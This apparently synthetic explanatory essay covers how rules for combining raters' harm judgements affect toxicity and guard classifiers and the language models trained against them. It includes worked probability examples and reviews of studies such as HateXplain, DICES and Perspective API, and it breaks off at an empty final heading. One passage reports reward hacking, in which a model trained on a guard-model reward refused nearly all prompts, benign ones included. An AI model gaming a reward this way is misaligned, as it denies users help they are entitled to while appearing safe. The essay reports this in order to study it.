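# How label aggregation choices propagate when harm classifiers become optimization targets

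## From rater votes to a training target

Harm classifiers are models that score or label text as harmful or harmless, such as the toxicity classifiers that social platforms run on comments and the guard models that check users' requests to a chatbot and its replies. Developers usually train them on texts that people have rated, and raters often disagree. Most classifiers learn from one label per text, so someone has to combine the ratings into a single label before training. How they combine them affects more than content moderation, because developers also use harm classifiers to select a language model's training data and to score its answers during training.

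Several people rate an item, such as a post, a request or a chatbot's reply. An aggregation rule turns their ratings into one training label, a classifier learns from many such labels, and a developer then uses the classifier. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first steps. It took 2,520 machine-generated posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, and had a language model write surrounding conversation for them, which made another 4,302 items. Six people, three from the group concerned and three outsiders, rated each item from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic). Any score above 3 counted as toxic. Group members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts.

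### The aggregation rules

Suppose two of five raters call a post harmful. Majority voting gives an item the label that more than half of its raters chose, so this post's label is "harmless". Averaging records the share of raters who called the item harmful, which gives the post a mean label (or soft label) of 0.4. The any-flag rule labels the post harmful because at least one rater did. Consensus filtering keeps only the items on which all raters agree, so it discards this post.

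Majority voting is the usual choice. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critical review of data annotation, describes it as standard practice, and *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) reports that toxicity datasets frequently rely on it. For the data used to train chatbots, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls majority voting standard for combining raters' preferences between two replies. It also mentions a milder practice related to consensus filtering, in which the makers of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated chatbot replies, left out samples with high disagreement when they released it.

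Aggregation rules differ in how much of the minority's input they preserve. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, point out that majority voting can erase that input from the label completely, whereas averaging only weakens it.

Some outvoted judgements should be discarded because the rater misread the text or clicked the wrong box. Others come from contested items, on which raters split for reasons other than carelessness, and telling the two apart takes work. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic reasoning in context, sorts its raters' disagreements into plain errors, cases where more than one answer was right, disagreements that follow from an earlier one, and a remainder that fits none of these. Its creators often found the sorting difficult because disagreement on one answer tends to cause disagreement on others.

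There is decent evidence that carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset whose labels are hateful, offensive and normal, and finds that 42.6% of all disagreement is between hateful and offensive. An even spread across the three pairs of labels would put about a third there, so the clustering is real but moderate, and hard cases produce careless mistakes as well as honest differences. For chatbot replies, Zhang and colleagues traced over 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request, which are mostly matters of taste. Safety figured in 16% of the disagreements they examined in one dataset and in none of those from the other, so the 75% figure should not be applied to judgements of harm.

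### Raters, rule and classifier

Problems with who the raters are, how a developer combines their votes, and what the classifier learns from the result need different remedies, but arguments about aggregation often conflate them. If nobody from the targeted group rates a post, no rule for combining votes can recover that group's judgement. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore treat the sampling of raters as a separate source of lost perspectives. They add that membership of a marginalized group does not by itself give a person the knowledge that makes the group's perspective valuable.

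Suvarna and colleagues trained and tested their own classifiers on the scores from group members alone. This changes whose votes count, but several members' ratings still have to be combined into one label, so the view of a member who disagrees with the others can be lost from the label just as an outvoted outsider's would be.

How a classifier generalizes from its labels also depends on factors no rater voted on. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of guard models, shows this clearly. The team started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe training examples, then doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. The resulting model reclassified certain borderline test items from unsafe to safe, although no rater's vote and no label had changed.

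Votes can also come from language models. To label the unlabelled data, the team ran several versions of its own models and combined their outputs by voting, using a small set of human-labelled samples as a guide. The safety labels matched a human-labelled validation set with an F1 above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right; 1 is perfect.) That is close agreement with one reference label per sample, but readers can't tell from the score which raters' dissent was dropped in producing that label.

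Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", which records disagreement between classifiers rather than between human raters. The team trained a stricter and a looser model on one half of the data, applied both to the other half, and marked as controversial whatever the two models labelled differently. Human raters may well disagree on the same examples, but the procedure includes no check for this.

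### Errors in both directions

Overblocking means treating content as harmful when the people concerned consider it harmless. For example, a gay man greets a friend online with a slur that their circle reclaimed years ago, and the platform deletes the comment. Underprotection means treating content as harmless when the people it targets consider it harmful. For example, a stranger comments on a Muslim shopkeeper's holiday photo to ask when he is going home for good, and the comment stays up because most raters took it for small talk.

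The outvoted rater could be the one who understood the greeting in the first case or the one who saw the insult in the second. A dissenting rater may recognize harm that others miss or benign speech that others misread, so discarding that rater's vote can produce either a false negative or a false positive. Suvarna and colleagues measured both, using "missed harm" for cases where outsiders fail to see what group members find toxic and "amplified harm" for cases where outsiders object to what members find benign. Amplified harm was more common for most groups, including women, Jewish people, Black people and LGBTQ+ people. Missed harm was more common in posts about Asian people, and the two rates were closer in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

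In this dataset, outsiders more often flag posts that the minority group finds harmless than miss posts that it finds harmful. The figures are limited because the posts are synthetic, the raters all lived in the United States, and three people stand in for a whole community on each item. Agreement among raters was also modest, with Krippendorff's alpha (0 at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.30 to 0.47 across the groups, so some of that 27.5% is surely noise.

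The any-flag rule protects dissent in only one direction. It labels a post harmful if even one rater does, however many others disagree. It still overrules a lone rater who calls a post harmless, as majority voting does, and it needs only one opposing vote to do so rather than a majority.

### What developers do with the classifier

The damage from a wrong label depends on how the classifier is used, and especially on optimization pressure, which is how far selection or training can move outputs towards those the classifier scores well.

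A run-time filter blocks or passes a text when someone posts it or a chatbot produces it. Optimization pressure is low because the filter does not change the model that wrote the text. The operator can move the cut-off without retraining anything. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. On requests from the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version's F1 (here out of 100) was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another benchmark, Aegis, the same classifier scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The order flipped because the two benchmarks draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

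An operator can increase the optimization pressure on the classifier at run time through best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes several replies and the user sees only the one with the best score. The pressure increases with the number of replies.

A data filter selects what a model learns from. A developer may drop documents above a certain harm score before training. In rejection sampling, the model writes many replies to each prompt, a scoring model ranks them, and the developer trains the model further on the best. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives 10 to 30 or more replies per prompt as typical of successful implementations. The classifier's scores influence the language model being trained, but in any one round they can only select from texts already in the pool. Errors are harder to notice than those of a run-time filter, because a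 user can complain when their comment vanishes, but no user sees that a kind of text is missing from the training data.

When a classifier's score is used as a reward, training tries to raise that score over many steps. The model's answers shift, the classifier scores the new answers, and they shift again, possibly towards text unlike anything the raters saw. Turning a filter into a reward takes very little work. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes the probabilities that a guard model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe", divides the first by the sum of the two, and uses the result as the safety part of the reward. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a scoring model partly on ordinary safety classification datasets and then uses it as a reward. In pipelines like these, labels settled by vote for one purpose can end up affecting how a language model is trained.

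A safety reward can also come from a written specification. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI method that assigns each prompt a safety category with a written specification of what counts as unsafe. Training then penalizes unsafe answers by severity and rewards the other answers for helpfulness. Such a specification can still hide disagreement about harm, though not through an aggregation rule.

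The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* illustrates how strongly a reward can change a model's behavior. The team trained a small language model with a reward of 1 when the guard rated both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Answers rated controversial therefore received 0, just like unsafe ones. When the model answered without a reasoning stage, training raised the share of answers a separate judge found safe from 47.5% to 99.7%, and the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many refusals were appropriate, since 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful. But if the refusal rate covers the full set, the model must also have refused at least about 135 of the 210 benign prompts. Refusing nearly everything is a crude form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. The choice of aggregation rule need not have contributed,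 since a refusal would be labeled safe under any of the rules. When the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, with 86.5% of answers judged safe.

### Reinforcement learning and DPO

A reward model gives each output a single score, which training tries to raise. In the classic recipe that Lambert sets out, the reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, but a harm classifier can take its place or supply part of the score. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This cycle then repeats. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model, with a strength written β (beta). In the ideal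 result, each reply's probability equals its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two replies were equally likely at the start and score 0.9 and 0.5. With β at 1, the higher-scoring reply ends up about 1.5 times as likely as the other, and with β at 0.1, about 55 times as likely. A small β can therefore turn a modest difference in scores into near-exclusion of the lower-scoring reply.

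Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or the cycle of writing and scoring replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences with a simple cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. The data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For each pair, the algorithm measures how much the model has raised or lowered the probability of each reply relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, then adjusts the model to widen the gap in favour of the chosen one. Often both probabilities fall, and the rejected reply's falls further. According to Lambert, DPO and its variants tend to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but developers of leading models still use them widely because they are much simpler to run. The chosen reply in each pair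 can be picked by a harm classifier or by a majority vote of raters. The basic DPO loss contains no vote count and weights every pair equally, so a pair that raters decided by three to two counts as much as a unanimous one.

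## What majority voting and averaging keep and discard

All the aggregation rules start from the number of raters who flagged an item as harmful. That count depends on p, the chance that a randomly drawn rater from the pool flags the item. If a share m of the pool belongs to the group the item concerns, and members flag it with probability g and other raters with probability o, then p = m × g + (1 − m) × o. The rules depend only on p, so they treat two items with the same p the same way, even if members are more likely to flag one and other raters are more likely to flag the other.

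### The rules as formulas

Suppose n raters judge an item independently, and each flags it as harmful with probability p. The probability that none of them flags it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the any-flag rule labels it harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each rater independently flags an item with probability p, a majority of three raters labels it harmful with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The first term covers the three ways exactly two raters can flag it, and the second covers all three flagging it. With five raters, the probability is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

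The mean label equals p on average for any number of raters, and typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Consensus filtering keeps the item with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ, where the first term is the chance of all n raters choosing "harmful" and the second is the chance of all n choosing "harmless".

### Two comments

In this invented example, a minority group supplies 20% of the raters for two comments. Comment A demeans the group in terms outsiders tend to miss. Members flag it with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1, so a randomly chosen rater flags it with probability p = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. In comment B, one member greets another with a reclaimed word. Members flag it with probability 0.05 and others with probability 0.7, so p = 0.57. In the members' view, A is harmful and B is harmless. The table gives the chance that each rule labels them harmful.

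| Rule | A, 3 raters | A, 5 raters | B, 3 raters | B, 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 17% | 11% | 60% | 63% |
| Any-flag rule | 59% | 78% | 92% | 99% |

Hiring more raters makes majority voting worse on both comments. With 25 raters, A gets a harmful label about 0.5% of the time and B about 76% of the time. A larger panel gives a more consistent label, but that label reflects the majority view of the whole pool. Most of the pool sees nothing wrong with A, so adding raters makes the vote more likely to discard the group's judgement.

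The any-flag rule with three raters reduces underprotection, flagging A 59% of the time, up from 17%. But it also makes overblocking worse, because it flags B 92% of the time, up from 60%.

Consensus filtering often discards A and B, but it doesn't correct their labels when it keeps them. With three raters, it keeps A 42% of the time, and 96% of those times the label is "harmless". It keeps B 26% of the time, and 70% of those times the label is "harmful".

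Averaging keeps some of the dissent, but it scores B at 0.57 and A at 0.26, whereas members of the group would rank A higher. Moving the cut-off can't fix this. If a rule uses only the number of flags, and an extra flag never turns a harmful label into a harmless one, its chance of producing a harmful label can't fall as p rises. Any such rule therefore labels B harmful at least as often as A. With these flag rates, A's p would exceed B's only if the group supplied more than 41% of the raters.

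Reserving one of three seats for a group member also doesn't help much. Under majority voting, comment A's chance of a harmful label rises only from 16.8% to 17.2%, because the member still needs an outsider to agree. Comment B improves a little more, with its chance falling from 60% to 51%. To label both comments correctly most of the time, a rule must take into account who cast each vote, for instance by weighting groups.

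### Who the dissenters are

The example assumes that group membership strongly predicts how raters label a post, but the link is weaker among real raters. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and answer questionnaires about their beliefs. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters gave them 3.59, a much smaller gap than the example's 0.9 and 0.1. Black and white raters did not differ significantly on posts in African American English.

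Beliefs mattered much more. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those who thought hate speech harms its targets found them more racist (0.53). In a second study, with 571 posts and six raters per post, conservative raters found African American English more offensive and rated posts containing a reclaimed slur as markedly more racist.

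Real ratings show the same pattern as comments A and B. Raters with certain attitudes tend not to flag comments that demean Black people, and tend to flag comments written the way some Black people talk. The evidence for over-flagging is weaker, with a correlation of only 0.09 between racist beliefs and racism ratings for African American English in the larger group of raters. Ratings differ more by attitude than by race, so a developer who balances the panel by race alone may change the majority label very little.

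The most detailed record for chatbots comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The team had people try to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, then asked a balanced pool of US raters to judge 350 of the conversations. After the team removed careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with three to five in most such tasks. An in-house safety expert also labelled every conversation, and a panel of five experts checked each label.

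The crowd's majority label differed from the expert's on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. This gap arises because majority voting labels a conversation safe when fewer than half the raters flag it, and only a third of all the ratings were "unsafe". With 104 raters, chance in who was selected can't explain a gap this large.

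The crowd's leniency is more striking because DICES applies an any-flag rule to each rater's answers. Raters answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and a single "yes" made the rater's verdict "unsafe". The labels therefore combine a strict rule within each rater's answers with a lenient rule across raters. The expert label isn't the truth either, since the experts write the guidelines.

Demographic categories can hide dissent too. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical analysis of such ratings, found that race and ethnicity predicted ratings only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the conversation. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a conversation as unsafe and East Asian women were less likely, so an average over "Asian raters" would hide the difference between them.

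Demographics leave most disagreement unexplained. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had the same 100 people rate the harm of 150 chatbot requests on a scale from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation, or 7% when the model included trait interactions, while features of the request explained 27%. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation lies between requests by design, which limits what traits could explain, and they call the disagreement systematic. Even so, a developer who knew a rater's background would predict that rater's score poorly.

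Whether dissenting raters are stricter or more lenient also depends on the material. Liberal raters gave lower harm scores than conservatives to the requests in PluriHarms, but higher scores to the anti-Black posts in the study by Sap and colleagues. No group is consistently stricter, so a developer can't simply count one group's votes double.

### Outvoted labels in sexism data

In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) examined what outvoted raters saw in posts that might be sexist. They gave each post in two datasets the label that the fewest raters had chosen, then compared these labels with the majority labels.

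In one dataset of about 5,700 tweets, five raters judged whether each tweet was sexist, and all five agreed on 66% of them. Switching to the minority label for the remaining third reverses the verdict on each of those tweets, yet it raised the share labelled sexist only from 31.5% to 34.3%. The reversals must nearly cancel out, so majority voting had discarded "sexist" labels on roughly 18% of all the tweets and "not sexist" labels on roughly 16%.

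The other dataset, from Gab and Reddit, sorts sexist posts into eleven kinds. Pandya and colleagues identified five that raters easily overlook: threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescending advice and support for mistreating individual women. These made up 26% of the minority labels, 11% of the majority labels and 12% of the labels an expert decided. Each rater could pick only one kind per post, so when a post both dehumanised women and used a slur, most raters picked the slur. A classifier trained on the majority label would still learn that such a post is sexist, but not that it dehumanises women.

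That 26% needs some discounting, because picking the rarest label on each post will turn up rare kinds even if the dissenters clicked at random. The size of the gap is also unclear, since condescending advice rises from 0.9% to 4.6% in one of the paper's breakdowns and from 3.3% to 4.1% in another.

To check for noise, Pandya and colleagues had an expert read 100 disputed posts from each dataset. The expert judged 69% of the disagreements valid in the tweets and 76% in the other set. This was a low bar, since a disagreement counted as valid if someone could explain and justify the label. In the second set, most valid cases involved raters choosing between several labels that all fitted, which is not really a clash of values.

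Training on minority labels also hurt performance. A RoBERTa model (a small language model often used for classification) called 28% of the tweets sexist when trained on majority labels and 49% when trained on minority labels, although the share of tweets labeled sexist differed by only three percentage points between the two sets. When each model was scored against the kind of label it was trained on, F1 fell from 84 out of 100 with majority labels to 68 with minority labels. Noisy minority labels would produce that drop, but so would sincere ones, because reversing the verdict on disputed posts makes their labels inconsistent with those of similar posts on which everyone agreed.

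### When a dissenting vote is noise

Majority voting is good at removing careless errors. Suppose every careful reader finds a comment harmless, but one rater in ten clicks at random, so the chance that a given rater flags it is p = 0.05. A majority of five raters mislabels the comment about 0.1% of the time, while the any-flag rule mislabels it 23% of the time. If most comments are harmless, the any-flag rule could add many false alarms to a dataset that reflect nobody's view.

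In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should ask whether ratings express a view at all before asking how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers. Later work found that people often form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind. Raters may also understand a word such as "helpful" differently, in which case they disagree about what the question means rather than how to answer it.

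Some inconsistencies in individual raters' scores are hard to explain. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another, in the PluriHarms data, gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded, nearly identical request. Across three pairs of requests that the paper treats as equivalent, 17% of the raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points, though 71% stayed within 15. However, there were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

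Ghafouri and colleagues scored each PluriHarms rater for inconsistency. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of the requests and raises mean harm ratings by about 13 points out of 100. If so, the noise pulls labels towards "harmless" instead of cancelling out, and some apparent tolerance is inattention or guesswork.

Both figures look weaker on closer reading. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much, between six and seven points. For the label flips, the paper's appendix describes a simulation with panels of five, in which 17 of the 150 requests (11%) changed label when only consistent raters voted and 11 changed when only inconsistent raters did. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where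 the headline number comes from.

The bigger problem is how the paper measures inconsistency. It divides the spread of a rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the spread expected if the same rater's scores were grouped at random. But Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to run from benign to harmful, using a language model to rewrite each starting request at eleven levels of harm, so two requests about self-harm may well deserve different scores. A rater who gives 10 to a question about prevention and 90 to a request for methods counts as inconsistent, while one who gives every self-harm request a 90 counts as consistent.

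That could explain why "consistent" raters look stricter, even if the other raters aren't guessing. A filter built on this measure might discard the people who read most closely, which would lead to more innocent questions about grim subjects being blocked.

In response to other objections, Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. Background traits predict almost none of it, so the filter shouldn't mainly affect one demographic group. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

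Even researchers who defend preserving disagreement don't claim that all of it reflects raters' values. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) argues that developers should preserve variation between raters as an end in itself, but it excludes careless errors. Fazelpour and Fleisher defend only "relevant" disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, and still could not separate sincere disagreement from error in the remaining labels.

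The universal claim is therefore false, but that supports majority voting less than it might seem. In a hypothetical dataset, harmless comments with p = 0.05 outnumber comments like A by 20 to 1. With five raters, 39% of the comments like A and 20% of the harmless ones get exactly one flag. Because harmless comments are so common, only about 9% of the comments with a single flag are like A, so treating every lone flag as a suppressed value would usually be wrong.

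With two flags out of five instead of one, the share rises from 9% to 39%. Majority voting labels both cases "harmless", while averaging distinguishes them, with labels of 0.2 and 0.4. The share also depends on who raised the flag, which a vote count leaves out. If the records show that a single flag came from a group member and the other four raters were outsiders, the share is about 42% instead of 9%.

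Showing raters some items twice would also measure how consistent each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of the items for each rater, which at 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. The test would catch raters who click at random but miss one who misreads a reclaimed word the same way every time. It would also count against a careful rater who is torn over a hard case and answers differently the second time.

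## What a classifier learns from aggregated labels

No human has rated most of the texts a filter handles. The classifier scores these texts by their resemblance to rated ones, so the aggregation rule affects them only through the score.

### What the score estimates

Developers usually train a classifier to lower a loss called cross-entropy. For a text with label y and score s, both between 0 and 1, the loss is −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s). The loss shrinks as the score approaches the label.

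A classifier gives the same score s to all texts that share the features it extracts. If ȳ is the average label of those texts, their average cross-entropy loss is −ȳ log s − (1 − ȳ) log(1 − s). Its derivative, −ȳ/s + (1 − ȳ)/(1 − s), is zero at s = ȳ, where the loss is lowest. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score is therefore the average label of texts with the same features.

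With mean labels, that average is the average of p, the chance that a randomly drawn rater flags the text. It doesn't depend on the number of raters per text, so given enough texts, even one randomly chosen rater per text would lead to the same score.

With majority labels, the score is the average chance that a majority flags the text. For three raters who each independently flag the text with probability p, that chance is 3p² − 2p³.

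### When a threshold can undo the rule

If the features determine p exactly, the choice of aggregation rule hardly matters. One classifier outputs p, and the other, trained on the majority vote of three raters, outputs 3p² − 2p³. Both rank texts in the same order because 3p² − 2p³ increases with p. An operator can therefore block the same texts, those with p above 0.3, by setting the cut-off at 0.3 on the first classifier or 0.216 on the second. The equivalent cut-off is 0.657 for the any-flag rule with three raters and 0.073 for consensus filtering.

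If an operator leaves every cut-off at 0.5, the aggregation rule affects what gets blocked. Classifiers trained on mean and majority labels still block the same items, because both scores pass 0.5 when p, the probability that a rater flags the item, passes 0.5. A classifier trained on any-flag labels from three raters passes 0.5 at p = 0.21, so it blocks far more.

Majority labels also compress the low end of the scale. With five raters, texts with p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 get scores of 0.009 and 0.058, and a classifier trained on limited data may not separate them reliably. That alone makes mean labels the better choice for a developer who wants a strict filter.

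### When the order reverses

Real classifiers give the same score to some texts that people would tell apart, and different aggregation rules can then rank those texts differently. In an invented example, one group of posts consists of veiled insults, each of which 40% of raters recognise (p = 0.4). A second group consists of posts built around a slur. Half are attacks on strangers (p = 0.75), and half are greetings between friends (p = 0). The classifier can't separate the attacks from the greetings from the text alone, so it gives every post in the second group the same score.

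| Training labels | Score, group one | Score, group two |
|---|---|---|
| Mean label | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| Majority of 3 raters | 0.352 | 0.422 |
| Majority of 5 raters | 0.317 | 0.448 |
| Any-flag rule, 3 raters | 0.784 | 0.492 |
| Consensus filtering, 3 raters | 0.229 | 0.293 |

Switching from mean to majority labels moves the slur posts ahead of the veiled insults, because a majority vote moves each text's score towards the nearer end of the scale. The veiled insults fall from 0.4 to 0.352. Half of the slur posts rise from 0.75 to 0.844 and the other half stay at 0, so the group averages 0.422. Larger panels move the scores further, and with a very large panel the veiled insults would score 0 and the slur posts would average 0.5.

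No cut-off can fix this, because the two classifiers rank the groups in opposite orders. If moderators have time to remove only one group, those using the mean-label classifier remove the veiled insults and leave the attacks up. Those using the majority-label classifier remove the slur posts, including greetings that nobody minded, and leave the veiled insults up. Each ranking is correct for the label the classifier was trained on. A large panel would vote all the veiled insults harmless and half of the slur posts harmful, yet a randomly chosen rater is slightly more likely to object to a veiled insult than to a slur post.

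Replacing mean labels with three-rater majorities moves any group's score by less than 0.1, so two groups can swap ranks only if their mean labels are within about 0.19 of each other. With five raters, the limit is about 0.29. Choosing between mean and majority labels therefore reorders the middle of the scale, where most contested items are, but won't rank small talk as more harmful than a death threat.

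### Three classifiers on HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, which found that much of the disagreement in HateXplain was between "hateful" and "offensive", also trained classifiers on the dataset. Three raters labeled each of the 20,148 posts, and they disagreed on nearly half the training posts. The study fine-tuned BERT, a forerunner of RoBERTa, in three ways. The first classifier learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, so a post with two votes for hateful and one for offensive had targets of 0.67 for hateful and 0.33 for offensive. (Its loss, KL divergence, has the same minimum as cross-entropy.) The third had a separate output, or head, for each of 106 raters, and the study averaged the heads to get a prediction.

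| Training | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, split posts | Confidence on boundary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Per-rater heads | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

The last column gives the average confidence of wrong answers on posts that raters split between hateful and offensive, with no rater choosing any other label. On those posts, soft labels reached 60.5% accuracy, which is not a significant gain over the 59.5% for majority labels.

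*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* interprets the accuracy gap of at least 22 points between posts raters agreed on and posts they split on as a failure that no change to training could fix. The figures can't support that conclusion because the study scored even the split posts against the majority label, so a classifier that sided with the outvoted rater would be marked wrong.

Some gap would appear even with a perfect classifier. In a simpler case, there are two labels and three raters, each of whom flags a post with probability p. Exactly two raters flag it with probability 3p²(1 − p), and exactly one does with probability 3p(1 − p)², so the majority label on a split post is "harmful" with probability p. For posts with p = 0.7, even a classifier given p could match the label on only 70% of the split posts, compared with 93% of the unanimous ones. This 23-point gap doesn't come from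 any failure to learn. HateXplain has three labels and a mixture of posts, so the near match with the observed gap is partly luck, but the observed gap can't by itself show that majority voting did damage.

The lack of an accuracy gain from soft labels is also unsurprising. When the features nearly determine the vote shares, mean and majority labels usually favour the same answer but differ in how strongly they favour it. This difference appears in the confidence column, where the value falls from 0.71 to 0.65.

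The fall to 0.50 with per-rater heads is significant, but averaging 106 conflicting outputs would flatten the result however well each head had captured its rater's view. The study acknowledges that averaging combines the raters' judgements again and can obscure a minority view that individual heads had learned. On split posts whose majority label was "offensive", accuracy with the heads was 24.5%, about half that of the other two classifiers.

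Overconfidence on posts that divide raters is the better-supported finding. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard loss as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the majority label. For a single text, that loss is lowest when the classifier is completely certain of the majority label, even if the raters voted three to two. In one of the paper's datasets, five people judged whether each text was offensive, and an average of 83% sided with the majority. A classifier that was certain of every majority label would overstate agreement by 17 percentage points on average.

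HateXplain also asked raters to highlight the words that justified their labels, which helps check whether disagreements came from careless reading. Among pairs who chose different labels on the hateful/offensive posts, 73% had highlighted substantially the same words. Pairs who chose the same label overlapped no more than pairs who disagreed. This suggests that many raters noticed the same words but judged them differently, although raters can easily highlight the same words in a short post with one obvious slur. Because the dataset has only three raters per post and no record of their backgrounds, it can't be used to separate cultural differences from personal ones.

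### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the well-known harm classifier Perspective API in 2017 as a free service for publishers and researchers. Its scores looked like mean labels. According to documentation quoted by a GitHub user, a score of 0.8 meant "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones that would probably drive people out of the conversation.

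Jigsaw's public data and training method both fit that reading. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that 3 to 10 people had rated each comment in Civil Comments, Jigsaw's archive of news comments, and that some comments had far more raters. If 7 out of 10 called a comment toxic, a system trained on the data might predict a 70% likelihood. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that outputs a probability of toxicity between 0 and 1, trained with cross-entropy on 38 million human-labelled records. If those labels were vote shares, the raw output would estimate the average p of texts that the model treats as similar.

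Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that a published score expresses the model's confidence under an assumed even split between toxic and non-toxic text, not severity or agreement among raters. According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, which they cite, the company normalised scores against a set with that split.

The same score can imply a very different chance of toxicity when the share of toxic comments changes. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that a comment is toxic when half of all comments are. In a comment section where 8% are toxic, the same evidence implies a chance of about 26%. This rescaling doesn't change how comments rank, so a publisher could compensate by testing cut-offs on its own comments. Researchers often skipped this test. Hartmann and colleagues describe studies that turned scores into yes-or-no labels at improvised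 cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting them. Even if the scores were true vote shares, a cut-off of 0.7 would label a comment non-toxic when 65% of people found it toxic.

Cut-offs also went out of date. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, although nobody's votes on those prompts had changed.

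Perspective took a short text with no information about the speaker, the target or the preceding conversation, so a slur used as a greeting and the same slur used as an attack had to get the same score. Hartmann and colleagues add that it scored only the first 501 characters. Outsiders can measure the resulting disparities but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were or how they worked.

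A well-calibrated average would still hide differences between groups. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

Perspective's influence extended well beyond comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter language models' training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Some researchers used Perspective's scores both to train classifiers and to evaluate them, so any errors a classifier had copied from Perspective counted as correct answers.

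Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the end of service. The company stopped taking usage requests in February and offers no direct migration support. It explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI capabilities have evolved. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study the classifier. Its open-source substitute, Detoxify, still reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity because its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions.

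### Language models as labellers

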